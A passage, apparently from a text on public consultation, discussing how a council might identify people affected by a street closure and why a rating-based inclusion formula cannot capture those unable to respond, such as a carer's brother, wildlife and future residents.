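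The council can improve its chances by asking everyone it contacts, "Who would this make life harder for?" A pharmacist would probably think of the carers, and might think of the nurse. The council still can't be sure the list is complete, however many people answer.

The carer's brother cannot rate a statement or describe a concern, so the inclusion gap formula has no number to use for him. Using the carer's rating instead would measure her opinion. If the council closed the street for a trial month, it could count how often he still got to the pharmacy, and volunteers could count dead toads on the diversion route. These counts would test the decision, not the wording of the statement, and would come only after some of the harm had happened. A trial held now could not count future residents.
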